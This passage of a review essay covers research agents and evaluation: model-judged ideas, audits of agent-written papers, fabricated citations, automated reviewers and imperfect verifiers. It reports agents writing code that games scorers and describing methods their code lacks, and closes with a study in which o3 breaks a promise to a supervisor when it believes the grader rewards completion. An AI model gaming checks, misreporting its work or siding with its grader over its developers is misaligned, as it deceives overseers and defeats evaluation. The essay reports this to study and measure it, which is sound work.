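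Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, came to a much less favourable conclusion. They had language models generate hypotheses from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then asked the preprints' authors to rate them, receiving 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. They also prompted three models to rate the hypotheses on the same qualities, and no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality.

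The figures in *IdeaScientist* aren't quite comparable with each other, because an average of two experts is less noisy than one expert. If any two experts correlate at r, a third would correlate with the average of the first two at

r / √((1 + r)/2),

which is 0.63 when r is 0.56. The best grader, at 0.59, was therefore slightly below the level expected of another expert. With only 50 proposals, however, the 95% confidence interval around 0.56 runs from about 0.33 to 0.73, so the study can't settle such a small difference.

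Several differences between the studies, including the task, could explain the gap between 0.59 and 0.35. Liu and colleagues' experts read full proposals and scored qualities such as clarity and specificity, which can be judged from the text alone. The scientists in the survey judged whether short hypotheses were new, feasible and probably true, which requires knowledge of the field.

A grader's correlation also depends on how much the ideas vary in quality. The 50 proposals came from nine systems, some probably much weaker than others, which would make the proposals easier to rank. A grader with a correlation of 0.55 on one set of ideas would reach only about 0.31 on a set with half the spread in quality.

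The same two people scored all 50 proposals, while the thousands of scientists in the survey each used its scale in their own way. The scientists were also more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. The graders did better in most settings when told a scientist's own ideas, but the improvement was not significant for the best grader. The survey's graders were older models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1.

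Experts may simply agree less on the survey's questions. As a human benchmark, Bao and colleagues used reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, in which two reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better 61% of the time. If scores follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs on which two raters agree is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

so 61% corresponds to a correlation of 0.34. The 0.56 between the two experts in *IdeaScientist* corresponds to 69%. By this rough measure, a grader at 0.35 is about as close to a scientist as one reviewer is to another, although reviewing finished papers is a different task from rating hypotheses.

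Bao and colleagues also trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. In 69% of new pairs of biology hypotheses, it picked the one that a scientist had rated as more novel, so a model can learn some of the experts' taste.

A grader that perfectly reproduced the expert ratings from the 2024 study would not necessarily predict which ideas will work. It would have ranked the AI ideas above the human ones, but that lead disappeared once people had carried out the ideas.

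### Predicting the result of an experiment

The strongest case for letting models judge ideas comes from studies in which a model predicts the result before the experiment is run, though early results were poor. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that, without special training, models such as o3 were no better than chance at picking which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used results from public leaderboards to train small models for the same task.

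Newer models can predict some results without such training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, analysed 269 changes to existing solutions for eight Kaggle competitions. Three models had proposed the changes, intending half of the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted each new score, given the existing code, its score, the idea behind the change and the exact code change.

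Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the actual changes best, with an R² of 0.49 (a correlation of 0.70), and got the direction right 82% of the time. Kimi K3 did worst, with an R² of 0.13 and the right direction 69% of the time. Under a simple statistical model, running the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would on average give 70% of the gain from the best idea available.

The 82% is less impressive than a comparison with a coin toss suggests, because someone who knew only which changes were meant to help would have been right about 74% of the time. Opus 5.5 also made some large mistakes. In one case, GPT-6 Astra tried to make a dog-breed classifier worse by proposing stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its data. Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop in the score, but the score rose by one standard deviation of the changes on that task.

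Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on detecting toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds. All five models underestimated large changes. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so random variation in training may account for some of the errors. The models were also given more than the idea itself, and the three strongest did somewhat worse without the code change.

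Choosing a research question is harder than predicting the effect of a code change. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent NLP papers and had them propose 415 small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the agent that proposed it set a threshold for the result and estimated the probability of passing. Separate agents then attempted all 415. Kanke measured the accuracy of the estimates with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the result passed and 0 if it didn't. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always giving the average pass rate. A fresh copy of the same model given only the paper and the plans did about as well, so the agents' extra reading didn't measurably help.

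Passing a threshold doesn't make an experiment worthwhile, and whether a result passes depends on where the agent sets the threshold. Four agents or teams tested the same hypothesis, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed.

The agents also ranked their five proposals. Their first choice was the one that auditors later valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. The auditors were language models that had seen the results, so even this comparison includes no human judgement of value.

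In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judgements improve an agent's research. At each step, an agent wrote 15 candidate solutions to a machine-learning problem, and a model chose one to run. The scores below are averages over 20 tasks, where 0 is the worst result by any agent and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chose a candidate | Average score |
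|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model read the candidates and earlier results | 0.711 |
| A model also ran small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Ran all 15 and kept the best on validation data | 0.748 |

Choosing a candidate by reading alone achieved 42% of the improvement that came from running every candidate, and pilot experiments raised this to 70%. The pilots used part of the agent's 24 hours of computing time, so the agent fell behind and overtook the others only later in the run. Running all 15 candidates had an unfair advantage, because only the time spent on the chosen candidate counted towards the limit.

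## Checking the written paper against its sources, code and results

Once an agent has finished its paper, an auditor no longer has to predict how an experiment will turn out. Each sentence can be compared with the publication, file or program behind it. *ScientistOne*, a paper from Google Cloud, sorts the claims in a paper into four types, applied here to the review-sorting paper:

| Type of claim | Example | What has to support it | Available check |
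|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Earlier work found that easy examples should come first | A real publication with that finding | Database lookup for existence, a reader for content |
| Number | Accuracy was 91.4% | A recorded output | Re-execution or a provenance check |
| Method | The two classifiers differed only in the order of their reviews | Code that does this | A person or model who reads the paper and the code |
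| Conclusion | Sorting by length makes text classifiers more accurate | The other claims and sound reasoning from them | Judgement, often with a new experiment |

Code can therefore decide whether a number reproduces and whether a publication exists. The rest needs a reader.

### The ScientistOne audit

The Google team audited 75 papers by five research systems: The AI Scientist v2, AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist, AI-Researcher and the team's own ScientistOne. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computer-systems problems, such as finding the cheapest way to copy data between clouds. Every system used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write its code and text.

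The audit has four checks. The score check is the one described earlier, with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash as the model that extracts the paper's main result. With a mean re-run score s̄ and a standard deviation σ over five runs, the relative difference may be at most

max(1%, 3σ/|s̄|).

Code looks up each reference in four scholarly databases, and Gemini 3 Flash examines near misses. A reference that matches no record counts as invented.

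Gemini 3.1 Pro decides the other two checks by majority vote over several runs. One check looks for programs that break the task's rules, for example by storing the answers to known test cases. The other compares the method section with the code and counts a mismatch only if the paper describes a fundamentally different algorithm.

| System | Score reproduced | Broke the rules | Invented references | Method matched code |
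|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score column leaves out one problem whose scores depend on hardware speed. Among the four other systems, the share of papers whose score reproduced ranged from 42% to 92%, the share of references that were invented from 0% to 21%, and the share of papers that matched their code from 20% to 80%.

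No check covers conclusions, and the score check covers only one number per paper.

### What the failures were

A score check can fail even when the agent didn't make up the number. When the team re-ran AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs, five crashed because the system hadn't submitted helper files they needed. In four of The AI Scientist v2's seven failures, the reported score came from a different experiment. One paper reported 25.39, the result of a side experiment with part of the method removed, while the submitted code scored 22.79.

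*Beyond fabrication* found similar mix-ups in papers by other agents. Some reported a standard deviation as a mean or credited the new method with the baseline's result. One reported a running time of 1.57 seconds as a multiplier. A script that only searches the files for a matching number accepts 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers.

A paper can also report a nearly correct score for a method that doesn't exist. An AutoResearchClaw paper on scheduling database transactions reported a score of 3,311, 3% above the average from re-running its code. It credited the score to a system called STAR, which it said saved time by estimating the cost of each schedule. The code contained no such estimate and ran the full simulator every time. AutoResearchClaw writes its papers in a separate phase, where the writing agent can't see how the program works.

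Excluding The AI Scientist v2, the method check produced 95 findings in 25 papers. In 49 findings, a component the paper described was missing or broken, and in 37 the code used a different type of algorithm. The other nine, all from AutoResearchClaw, involved hidden switches or code that gamed the score.

Most of the invented references came from systems that wrote their bibliographies from the model's memory. DeepScientist's instructions required it to look up its sources, but it didn't in any of its 15 runs. One of AI-Researcher's entries credits a 2022 conference paper to "John Doe". AutoResearchClaw's three cases are one entry, repeated in three papers, that gives a real 2013 paper the wrong title. The audit therefore counts garbled references to real work as invented.

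The results for The AI Scientist v2 are the least reliable. The team had to rewrite much of the system for these tasks, and its scoring code in the starting template encouraged the most common rule violation, calling the scorer to tune the program. The team also changed how the system chose its final program but didn't regenerate the papers. As a result, the paper and the program came from different solutions in all 15 runs. *ScientistOne* advises against comparing this system with the others on rules and method. It treats the system's score results as valid, though the replaced programs may also explain some of the score mismatches.

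### How the team validated the model's verdicts

People reviewed every failure flagged by the first three checks (scores, references and rules) and removed a small number of false alarms, such as real papers that the database searches had missed. *ScientistOne* doesn't report how many there were, so the false-positive rate of the automated audit is unknown. For the method check, people reviewed only a sample, and the paper doesn't report the sample's size or how often the reviewers agreed with the model. The published figures for this check are the model's uncorrected votes.

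The team didn't measure how many faults the checks missed, but its case studies show that they missed some. One task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it faster. The scorer counted rows and characters without checking that values stayed in their columns, so a program could raise its score by moving values into the wrong columns. Programs from three systems did this. A majority of the five votes flagged AI-Researcher's program, but only two votes flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's, so both count as clean in the results table. The method check also found code that gamed the score in three of the 15 AutoResearchClaw papers, all of which the rule check had passed.

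Majority voting reduces false alarms, but it also lowers the detection rate of a grader that catches violations less than half the time. If each vote has an independent 40% chance of detecting a violation, at least one of five votes detects it 92% of the time, but a majority does so only 32% of the time. A team whose reviewers will check every flag anyway could send them any program with at least one vote against it.

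The choice of model can matter as much as the voting rule. *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 re-grade 30 of the submissions that GPT-6 Astra had graded for *Into the Unknown*. Opus 5.5 passed 12 on integrity and Astra passed 6, although each model was highly consistent with itself. The Google team used only Gemini 3.1 Pro for its two voting checks, and that model had also written all the papers.

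### The authors' own system

ScientistOne ranked first or tied for first on all four checks of an audit that its own developers designed. It works in three stages. The first follows citations from a few starting papers and reads up to 100 papers in full. The second develops programs in parallel branches and discards those flagged for breaking the rules. In the third, the system drafts an outline in which every factual claim has a tag that points to its evidence, such as a line in a log. Code checks the tags, a model looks for contradictions and overstatement, and the system revises the outline before writing the paper. Finally, a program called the Claim Verifier compares each claim in the draft with its evidence.

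These stages closely resemble the audit. Every reference comes from Semantic Scholar, one of the four databases the audit searches, so the audit is almost guaranteed to find no invented references. Readers still benefit from this design, and the other systems could adopt it. But the result is weaker evidence that ScientistOne's papers are sound in ways the audit doesn't test. The samples are also small, so a system whose scores reproduce only 78% of the time would still pass all 12 score checks about once in 20 attempts.

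ScientistOne's tags also make it possible to check all its numbers, and 627 of 639 matched the log line their tag pointed to. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as "80GB" in the name of a graphics card. But the check accepts differences of up to 5%, so it would not catch the review-sorting paper reporting the baseline's 88.9% as 91.4%, the new method's score.

ScientistOne's one mismatched paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code followed fixed rules and never called a model. Google's announcement, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), attributes this kind of description to the other systems. The appendix of the paper about ScientistOne lists a similar case from AI-Researcher, but the main text gives the example as ScientistOne's own failure.

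### Claims that drift from their evidence

A claim can be accurate when an agent first writes it but become false if the agent later changes the experiment. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* calls this "claim drift" and defines it as an unresolved mismatch between a claim that the system still presents as supported and the sources, code or experiments behind it. If the agent changes its method and updates the paper to match, the claim hasn't drifted.

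The paper describes XCIENTIST, a research system, and distinguishes three kinds of mismatch: between a source and the idea based on it, between the idea and the code, and between the experiment and the conclusion. In a traffic-forecasting project, for example, XCIENTIST planned to add a correction to an existing model, but its first program replaced the model. Crediting that program's score to the planned correction would have been drift, because the program didn't test the correction on the existing model. Later versions of the program restored the original model.

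The third relation covers conclusions, which the Google audit leaves out. XCIENTIST designed a memory system for language models that raised a measure of answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391. The records support a claim about the complete system, but they don't show which component caused the gain, because some of the tests that removed one component at a time were missing.

The XCIENTIST team audited its own system and three others on three research tasks. A language model extracted the main claims, searched the records and judged each relation, while code checked the quotations and recalculated numbers. The audit's claim drift rate is

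(D + U)/N,

where D is the number of confirmed mismatches, U the number of claims that the auditor couldn't verify, and N the number of claims that need the relation. Across three tasks and three relations, XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%. The other systems' rates ranged from 10% to 100%, and XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine comparisons.

Most of that difference comes from U. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, later searched again for evidence on every unverifiable claim. Adding up the paper's counts gives these totals, in which a claim can appear under more than one relation:

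| System | N | D | U | Drift rate | Mismatches after the second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 8.0% | 4 (1.1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 51.4% | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 64.0% | 16 (14.4%) |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 47.5% | 23 (18.9%) |

At first, EvoScientist and XCIENTIST had about the same share of confirmed mismatches (0.9% and 0.8%), and EvoScientist's high drift rate came almost entirely from missing evidence. The second search found more mismatches in the other systems' claims, so XCIENTIST's lead probably isn't due only to better record-keeping.

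People then reviewed 20 selected verdicts and kept 14. They changed the other six to "supported", five of them because they found records that the automated audit hadn't covered. An "unverifiable" verdict therefore depends partly on how well the auditor searches. That could favour XCIENTIST, because its developers built the audit and wrote the software that collected the other systems' records. The systems also made different claims, and the other systems' rates for the use of sources are based on only three to nine claims each.

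### Invented references in published work

Invented references also appear in papers with human authors. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports on a study of 2.5 million papers that found invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The rate in 2025 was more than 12 times the 2023 rate. Publishers had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the affected papers, and none of them because of the invented references.

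Machine-learning conferences have begun to reject papers that contain fabricated references. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) draws its test data from 688 submissions that two conferences rejected without review for this reason, 647 of them at ICLR 2026. According to *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), the detection service GPTZero flagged 9,000 of the 700,000 citations in that year's ICLR submissions for manual checking.

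Database lookups have to catch partly false references as well as entirely made-up ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 fabricated references in NeurIPS conference papers, of which 66 were entirely made up and 27 had some false details. Tools such as *CiteAudit* (2026) therefore compare the authors, venue, year and identifiers as well as the title.

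### Real references that don't support the sentence

Suppose the review-sorting paper says that training on short texts first makes classifiers more accurate, and cites a real study of curriculum learning. The study may have sorted its texts by vocabulary rather than length, or found a gain only on small datasets. In either case, the reference would pass a database lookup but wouldn't support the claim.

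*OpenBioRQ* (2026) measured how often citations support the claims they are attached to when AI agents answer open questions in biomedicine. Of 4,649 citations to real records, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A language model made these judgements, and a second model put the share pointing to the wrong paper at 10.6%.

One reason is that a model can cite a source for a statement it did not take from that source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study that traced how a model produces a statement and how it adds a citation, and found that the two processes were separable.

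The Google audit doesn't test whether cited papers support the claims they're cited for. ScientistOne's Claim Verifier does, but it uses a model to compare each claim with the cited paper's abstract, which often leaves out the conditions under which a result holds.

*Understanding before verifying* (2026) notes that a citing sentence may combine several statements, some of which the source was never meant to support. In "We sort reviews by length, as in earlier work, and save half the training time", the citation covers only the sorting. This is one reason it is difficult to check automatically whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. The paper's method first rewrites the sentence as the claim that the source should support, then looks for evidence.

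Small specialised models already do well on short, separate claims. Li, Li and Wan (2026), in *NLPCC 2026 Task 10*, describe a system that came second in a competition to check claims against the full text of the cited paper. The system had to label each claim as supported, overstated, on the same topic but without the evidence, or irrelevant. Its F1, averaged over the four labels, was 89.5%, but its score fell to 76.4% when it also had to identify a paragraph with the evidence.

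In cross-validation on the training data, one of the system's component models flagged 97.5% of the claims that lacked full support and 5.9% of the supported ones. If 10% of a paper's citations lacked support, about 65% of the model's flags would be correct. These rates may be optimistic, because claims about the same source could appear in both the training and test portions.

Language models check citations less accurately when the wrong passage resembles the right one. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested them on altered legal citations. The models detected 93% to 100% of citations to the wrong case. When the citation named the right case but the wrong passage, they detected only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hardest errors in court opinions and 51.5% to 82.7% in legal briefs. They often accepted a passage because it was on the same topic.

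Models' accuracy in checking citations also depends on whether they can read the cited paper. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that on MisCiteBench, a set of 6,350 incorrect citations from 254 fields, models were almost perfectly accurate when they could read the cited paper, but 66% to 80% accurate when it was behind a paywall.

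## Automated reviewers and selection by a system's own checks

A research agent chooses among many ideas, programs and drafts before it finishes a paper, and a language model often makes or guides those choices. The quality of the paper therefore depends partly on how well that model judges.

### What a reviewer model decides

Yamada and colleagues describe a more open-ended version of The AI Scientist that organises its experiments as a tree. Each node is a program with its results, and each branch is an attempt to repair or improve an earlier program. GPT-4o chooses which working programs to develop further, based on their scores, training behaviour and plots. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising program as the starting point for the next.

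In *Agent Laboratory* (2025), a model scores each program from 0 to 1 on how well its code and output match the research plan. The system keeps the highest-scoring programs and revises one of them at each step. A reviewer model scores successive drafts of the report. Three more reviewer agents then comment on the report, and another agent decides whether to finish or return to an earlier stage.

An early misjudgement can spread through such a system. Every later version may inherit unequal training if the model prefers the review-sorting program that trains one classifier for longer because its output looks more impressive. Few systems have an outside check on these choices. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, an external oracle guided only one of nine closed loops.

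### The AI Scientist's reviewer and conference decisions

The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer is built on OpenAI's o4-mini. It reads the text of a paper, writes five separate reviews following the NeurIPS conference guidelines, and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) described the system in *Nature* in March, and Yamada and colleagues' version from June describes the validation in detail. Sakana AI, the company behind the system, says the reviewer matches human performance.

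The team compared the reviewer's decisions with ICLR's on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and on a separate set from 2025 that o4-mini can't have seen in training. The human benchmark comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two independent committees judged the same submissions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

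| Reviewer | Rejected papers it also rejected | Accepted papers it rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | 55% | 17% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 | 48% | 17% | 66% |
| Second NeurIPS committee | 83% | 52% | 66% |

The Automated Reviewer and the second committee have similar balanced accuracies but make very different errors. The second committee rejected half of the papers that the first had accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected. Accepting so many rejected papers is a serious weakness when a pipeline uses the reviewer to filter its own output.

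The team also reports a higher F1 for the reviewer (0.62 and 0.67) than for the committee (0.49). F1 measures how well a reviewer finds acceptable papers, and it tends to rise with the share of acceptable papers in the sample. The conference had accepted 44% of the 2025 sample, compared with 27% of the NeurIPS papers. If its error rates had stayed the same, the committee would have scored about 0.57 on a sample with the 2025 acceptance rate, so the choice of papers accounts for nearly half of its deficit. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the two sets could explain the reviewer's higher F1. They also note that the accepted ICLR papers were final versions while the rejected ones were original submissions, which could bias the comparison.

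One added instruction can change how strict the reviewer is. In a smaller test with the normal prompt, the reviewer rejected 55% of the papers that had been rejected and 15% of those that had been accepted. Telling the model to reject when uncertain raised these figures to 82% and 41%, and telling it to accept when uncertain lowered them to 12% and 0%. The team also ran the reviewer on three generated papers that the team had submitted to an ICLR workshop. With the normal prompt, the reviewer rejected all three. After the team adapted the prompt to a workshop's lower standard, the reviewer accepted only the paper that the workshop's reviewers had favoured. Picking one of the three at random would have matched the workshop reviewers' choice a third of the time.

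That paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10 from the workshop's reviewers. When the team examined the paper's code, they found that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. The Automated Reviewer doesn't read code, so it can't detect such an overlap unless the paper reveals it. Human and AI authors can also mislead automated reviewers, and Yamada and colleagues list being easily fooled as one of the AI weaknesses that have proved hard to fix.

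Other tests show that an automated reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on the underlying model. *GUIDE* (2025) ran The AI Scientist's reviewer with three other models on ICLR 2025 papers and measured accuracies from 40.7% to 61.2%. In *AI-Researcher* (2025), six models had to pick the accepted paper from each of 32 pairs, and their accuracy ranged from 66% to 91%. The reviewer in *AppliedScientist* (2026) matched 76.2% of conference decisions with one model and 67.2% with another.

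### Agent Laboratory's scores and human scores

Agreement on conference papers may not carry over to papers that AI systems write. Agent Laboratory uses an adapted version of the first AI Scientist reviewer. In *The AI Scientist* (2024), that reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 65% on 500 ICLR papers, close to the human 66%. Agent Laboratory then wrote 15 papers, using three models to answer five research questions each, and ten doctoral students reviewed three papers apiece. The average overall scores, out of 10, were:

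| Model that wrote the papers | Automated score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| o1-mini | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| o1-preview | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| All | 6.1 | 3.8 |

Accepted NeurIPS papers average about 5.9, so the automated reviewer rated these papers slightly above that and the students rated them about two points below it. The automated reviewer and the students also ranked the models in opposite orders, so subtracting 2.3 points from every automated score would not correct the ranking. However, the differences between models are small and are based on five papers per model.

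Part of the excess probably arises because the system revises each draft using the reviewer's scores, which inflates the final score in the same way as reporting the best of many results on one test set. Self-preference may inflate it further. The student volunteers may also have been stricter than conference reviewers.

Automated reviewers don't always overrate their own system's work. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that the system's reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers the system had generated.

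*AppliedScientist* uses one set of reviews to guide the agent's revisions and a second set, which the agent never sees, only for evaluation. This separation prevents the agent from tailoring a paper to the comments that will determine its final score, but it helps less if both sets of reviews reward the same superficial qualities.

### Why more attempts don't make a passing result more reliable

An agent can keep trying until something passes its check. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argued that this strategy has a ceiling if the check sometimes passes wrong results. Suppose that a share p of attempts is right, and that the check passes right attempts at rate s and wrong ones at rate f. A passing attempt is then right with probability

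ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Take p = 0.05, s = 0.95 and f = 0.10. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are right and about 47.5 of these pass, while 950 are wrong and 95 of these pass. One passing attempt in three is right. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so the share stays at one third whether the agent makes ten attempts or ten million. (This check has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% as defined earlier. Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive" for a wrong attempt that passes.)

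More attempts do make it likelier that something passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) multiplies the two probabilities to get the chance of success. If the agent submits a random passing attempt, the example gives:

| Attempts | Chance that something passes | Chance of submitting a right result | Same, if no wrong attempt could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 79% | 26% | 39% |
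| 30 | 99% | 33% | 77% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 33% | 99% |

With few attempts, the imperfect check does nearly as well as one that never passes a wrong result. After about 30 attempts, more attempts add almost nothing. A sound proof checker avoids this limit because its false-positive rate f is effectively zero for the formal statement.

The odds that a passing attempt is right are p/(1 − p) × s/f, where p is the share of attempts that are right, s is the share of right attempts that pass, and f is the share of wrong attempts that pass. In the example the odds are 1 to 2, so 33% of passing attempts are right. Lowering f from 10% to 1% would raise that figure to 83%, while raising s to 100% would raise it only to 34%. A better agent would also help, since doubling p to 10% would raise it to 51%.

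On 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of those that deserved acceptance (s) and 52% of those that did not (f). If these rates held for a pipeline where 5% of papers deserved acceptance, only about 8% of the papers the reviewer accepted would deserve it. A pipeline that submits its highest-scoring paper may do better or worse than this, depending on how often poor papers get the highest scores.

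### When the remaining questions are hard

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on code by having language models write at least 200 solutions to each of a set of short Python problems. They used the standard tests as the check and a much larger set of tests as the ground truth. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the standard tests. Some models' passing solutions were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so more attempts couldn't bring those models up to its single-attempt accuracy.

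The share of accepted results that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts, which the formula doesn't predict for a single problem. This happened because the questions varied in difficulty. Suppose an agent gets half of its attempts right on easy questions and 1% on hard ones, with s and f as before. A passing attempt is then right 90% of the time on an easy question but only 9% on a hard one. The agent usually produces a passing attempt on an easy question within a few tries, so later passes come mostly from hard questions.

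In one of the team's comparisons, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models when a wrong result did four times as much harm as a right one did good. When wrong results were harmful enough, it was best to make no attempts. The tasks were short and had tests written by people, and the models are now old, so the best numbers for a current research agent could be quite different.

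Later work found similar problems in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that automatic grading overstated accuracy no matter how many solutions a model sampled. According to *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a passing answer is more likely to be wrong if the model needed many attempts to produce it. By the paper's formula, if one attempt in 50 passes and the check lets through 1% of wrong answers, about half of the passing answers are wrong. An auditor therefore needs to know how many attempts failed before the reported one.

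The problem may grow as a research project advances. *NOVA* (2026) argues that as new valid findings become rarer, even a small rate of wrong passes can fill the accepted results with invalid ones. In the earlier example, if p falls from 5% to 0.5%, fewer than 5% of passing results are right. An agent that builds on its accepted results can then repeat and reinforce the errors.

Checking each candidate several times can reduce random errors. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a guarantee for majority votes. If every invalid candidate has at most a one-in-three chance of passing each independent vote, then N votes per candidate keep the chance of any wrong selection in M decisions below δ, provided N is odd and

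N ≥ 18 ln(M/δ).

For 100 decisions and a 5% risk, that requires 137 votes per decision. Good average accuracy isn't enough for this guarantee, because a reviewer that judges 90% of papers correctly may still pass a particular kind of flawed paper almost every time. More votes would then make that mistake more certain.

### A preregistered test of stricter checks

A stricter check should improve results if it rejects many more wrong attempts but few more right ones. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested whether stricter checks improve results in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypothesis and main analysis before collecting the main data.

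One task was to write rules for scheduling factory orders. The other was rules for how much computing work vehicles should hand over to roadside computers, using data from taxis in Beijing. For each of 100 matched pairs per task, a small language model proposed 20 rules and a program drew 20 at random. The team then applied three levels of checking to the same rules: minimal screening, a full set of constraints, and the full set plus a worst-case stress test. At each level, the team took the passing rule with the best training score and tested it once on held-out data.

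The team predicted that the model's advantage over random rules would grow with strictness. The two tasks use different units:

| Level of checking | Advantage in scheduling | Advantage in the taxi task |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Full constraints | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Full constraints and stress test | +0.38 | +0.06 |

The increase in scheduling was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and the advantage in the taxi task fell. The paper's averages imply that the stress test lowered the held-out score of the model's taxi rules only slightly, by about 0.016, and raised that of the random rules by about 0.024.

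The two lower levels chose the same rule in all 100 scheduling pairs and in 99 of the 100 taxi pairs, so the study effectively compared two levels of strictness. In scheduling, a rule that produced an impossible schedule received a training score of minus one billion, so it would never be chosen if a workable rule was available. The model also received feedback from the full set of constraints while it wrote its rules.

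The stress test changed the chosen rule in 14 scheduling pairs and improved the held-out result in 10 of them. In the taxi task, it changed 23 choices and improved the result in one. In one pair, it replaced a rule that would have scored 0.524 on the held-out data with one that scored zero. In a later analysis that it had not planned in advance, the team found that the stress test helped when the roadside computers were busier.

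The main limit is the language model, which has 0.5 billion parameters and is far weaker than those in current research pipelines. The best of its 20 rules lost to the best of 20 random ones in nearly half of the pairs. The levels of strictness also barely differed in the taxi task, where they rejected 108, 110 and 112 of 310 test rules. The scheduling levels differed more (0, 2 and 13 of 119), but all the pairs drew on the same 154 orders, and the team says the study could have missed a real gain of up to about 0.26. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether stricter checks would help a capable research agent.

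The team suggests that more varied proposals would help more than stricter checks. Adding the random rules to the model's own raised the held-out scheduling result by 1.52 but brought no gain in the taxi task. The combined set also had 40 rules instead of 20, so some of the gain may come from having more candidates. The team plans a preregistered experiment on the mix of proposals.

### Training models to side with their grader

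Graders also select behaviour during training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the task well or to work out what the grader scores highly. The two are hard to distinguish because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its developers or its grader by changing what it believes about them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task and company leaders want honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and company leaders want the task completed. The first copy should be more honest if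 the model follows its developers, and the second should be more honest if it follows its grader.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and can complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The team used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
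|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

The team also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model followed the grader's supposed preference more as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set users against company leaders and no grader was involved. The late version had therefore not simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

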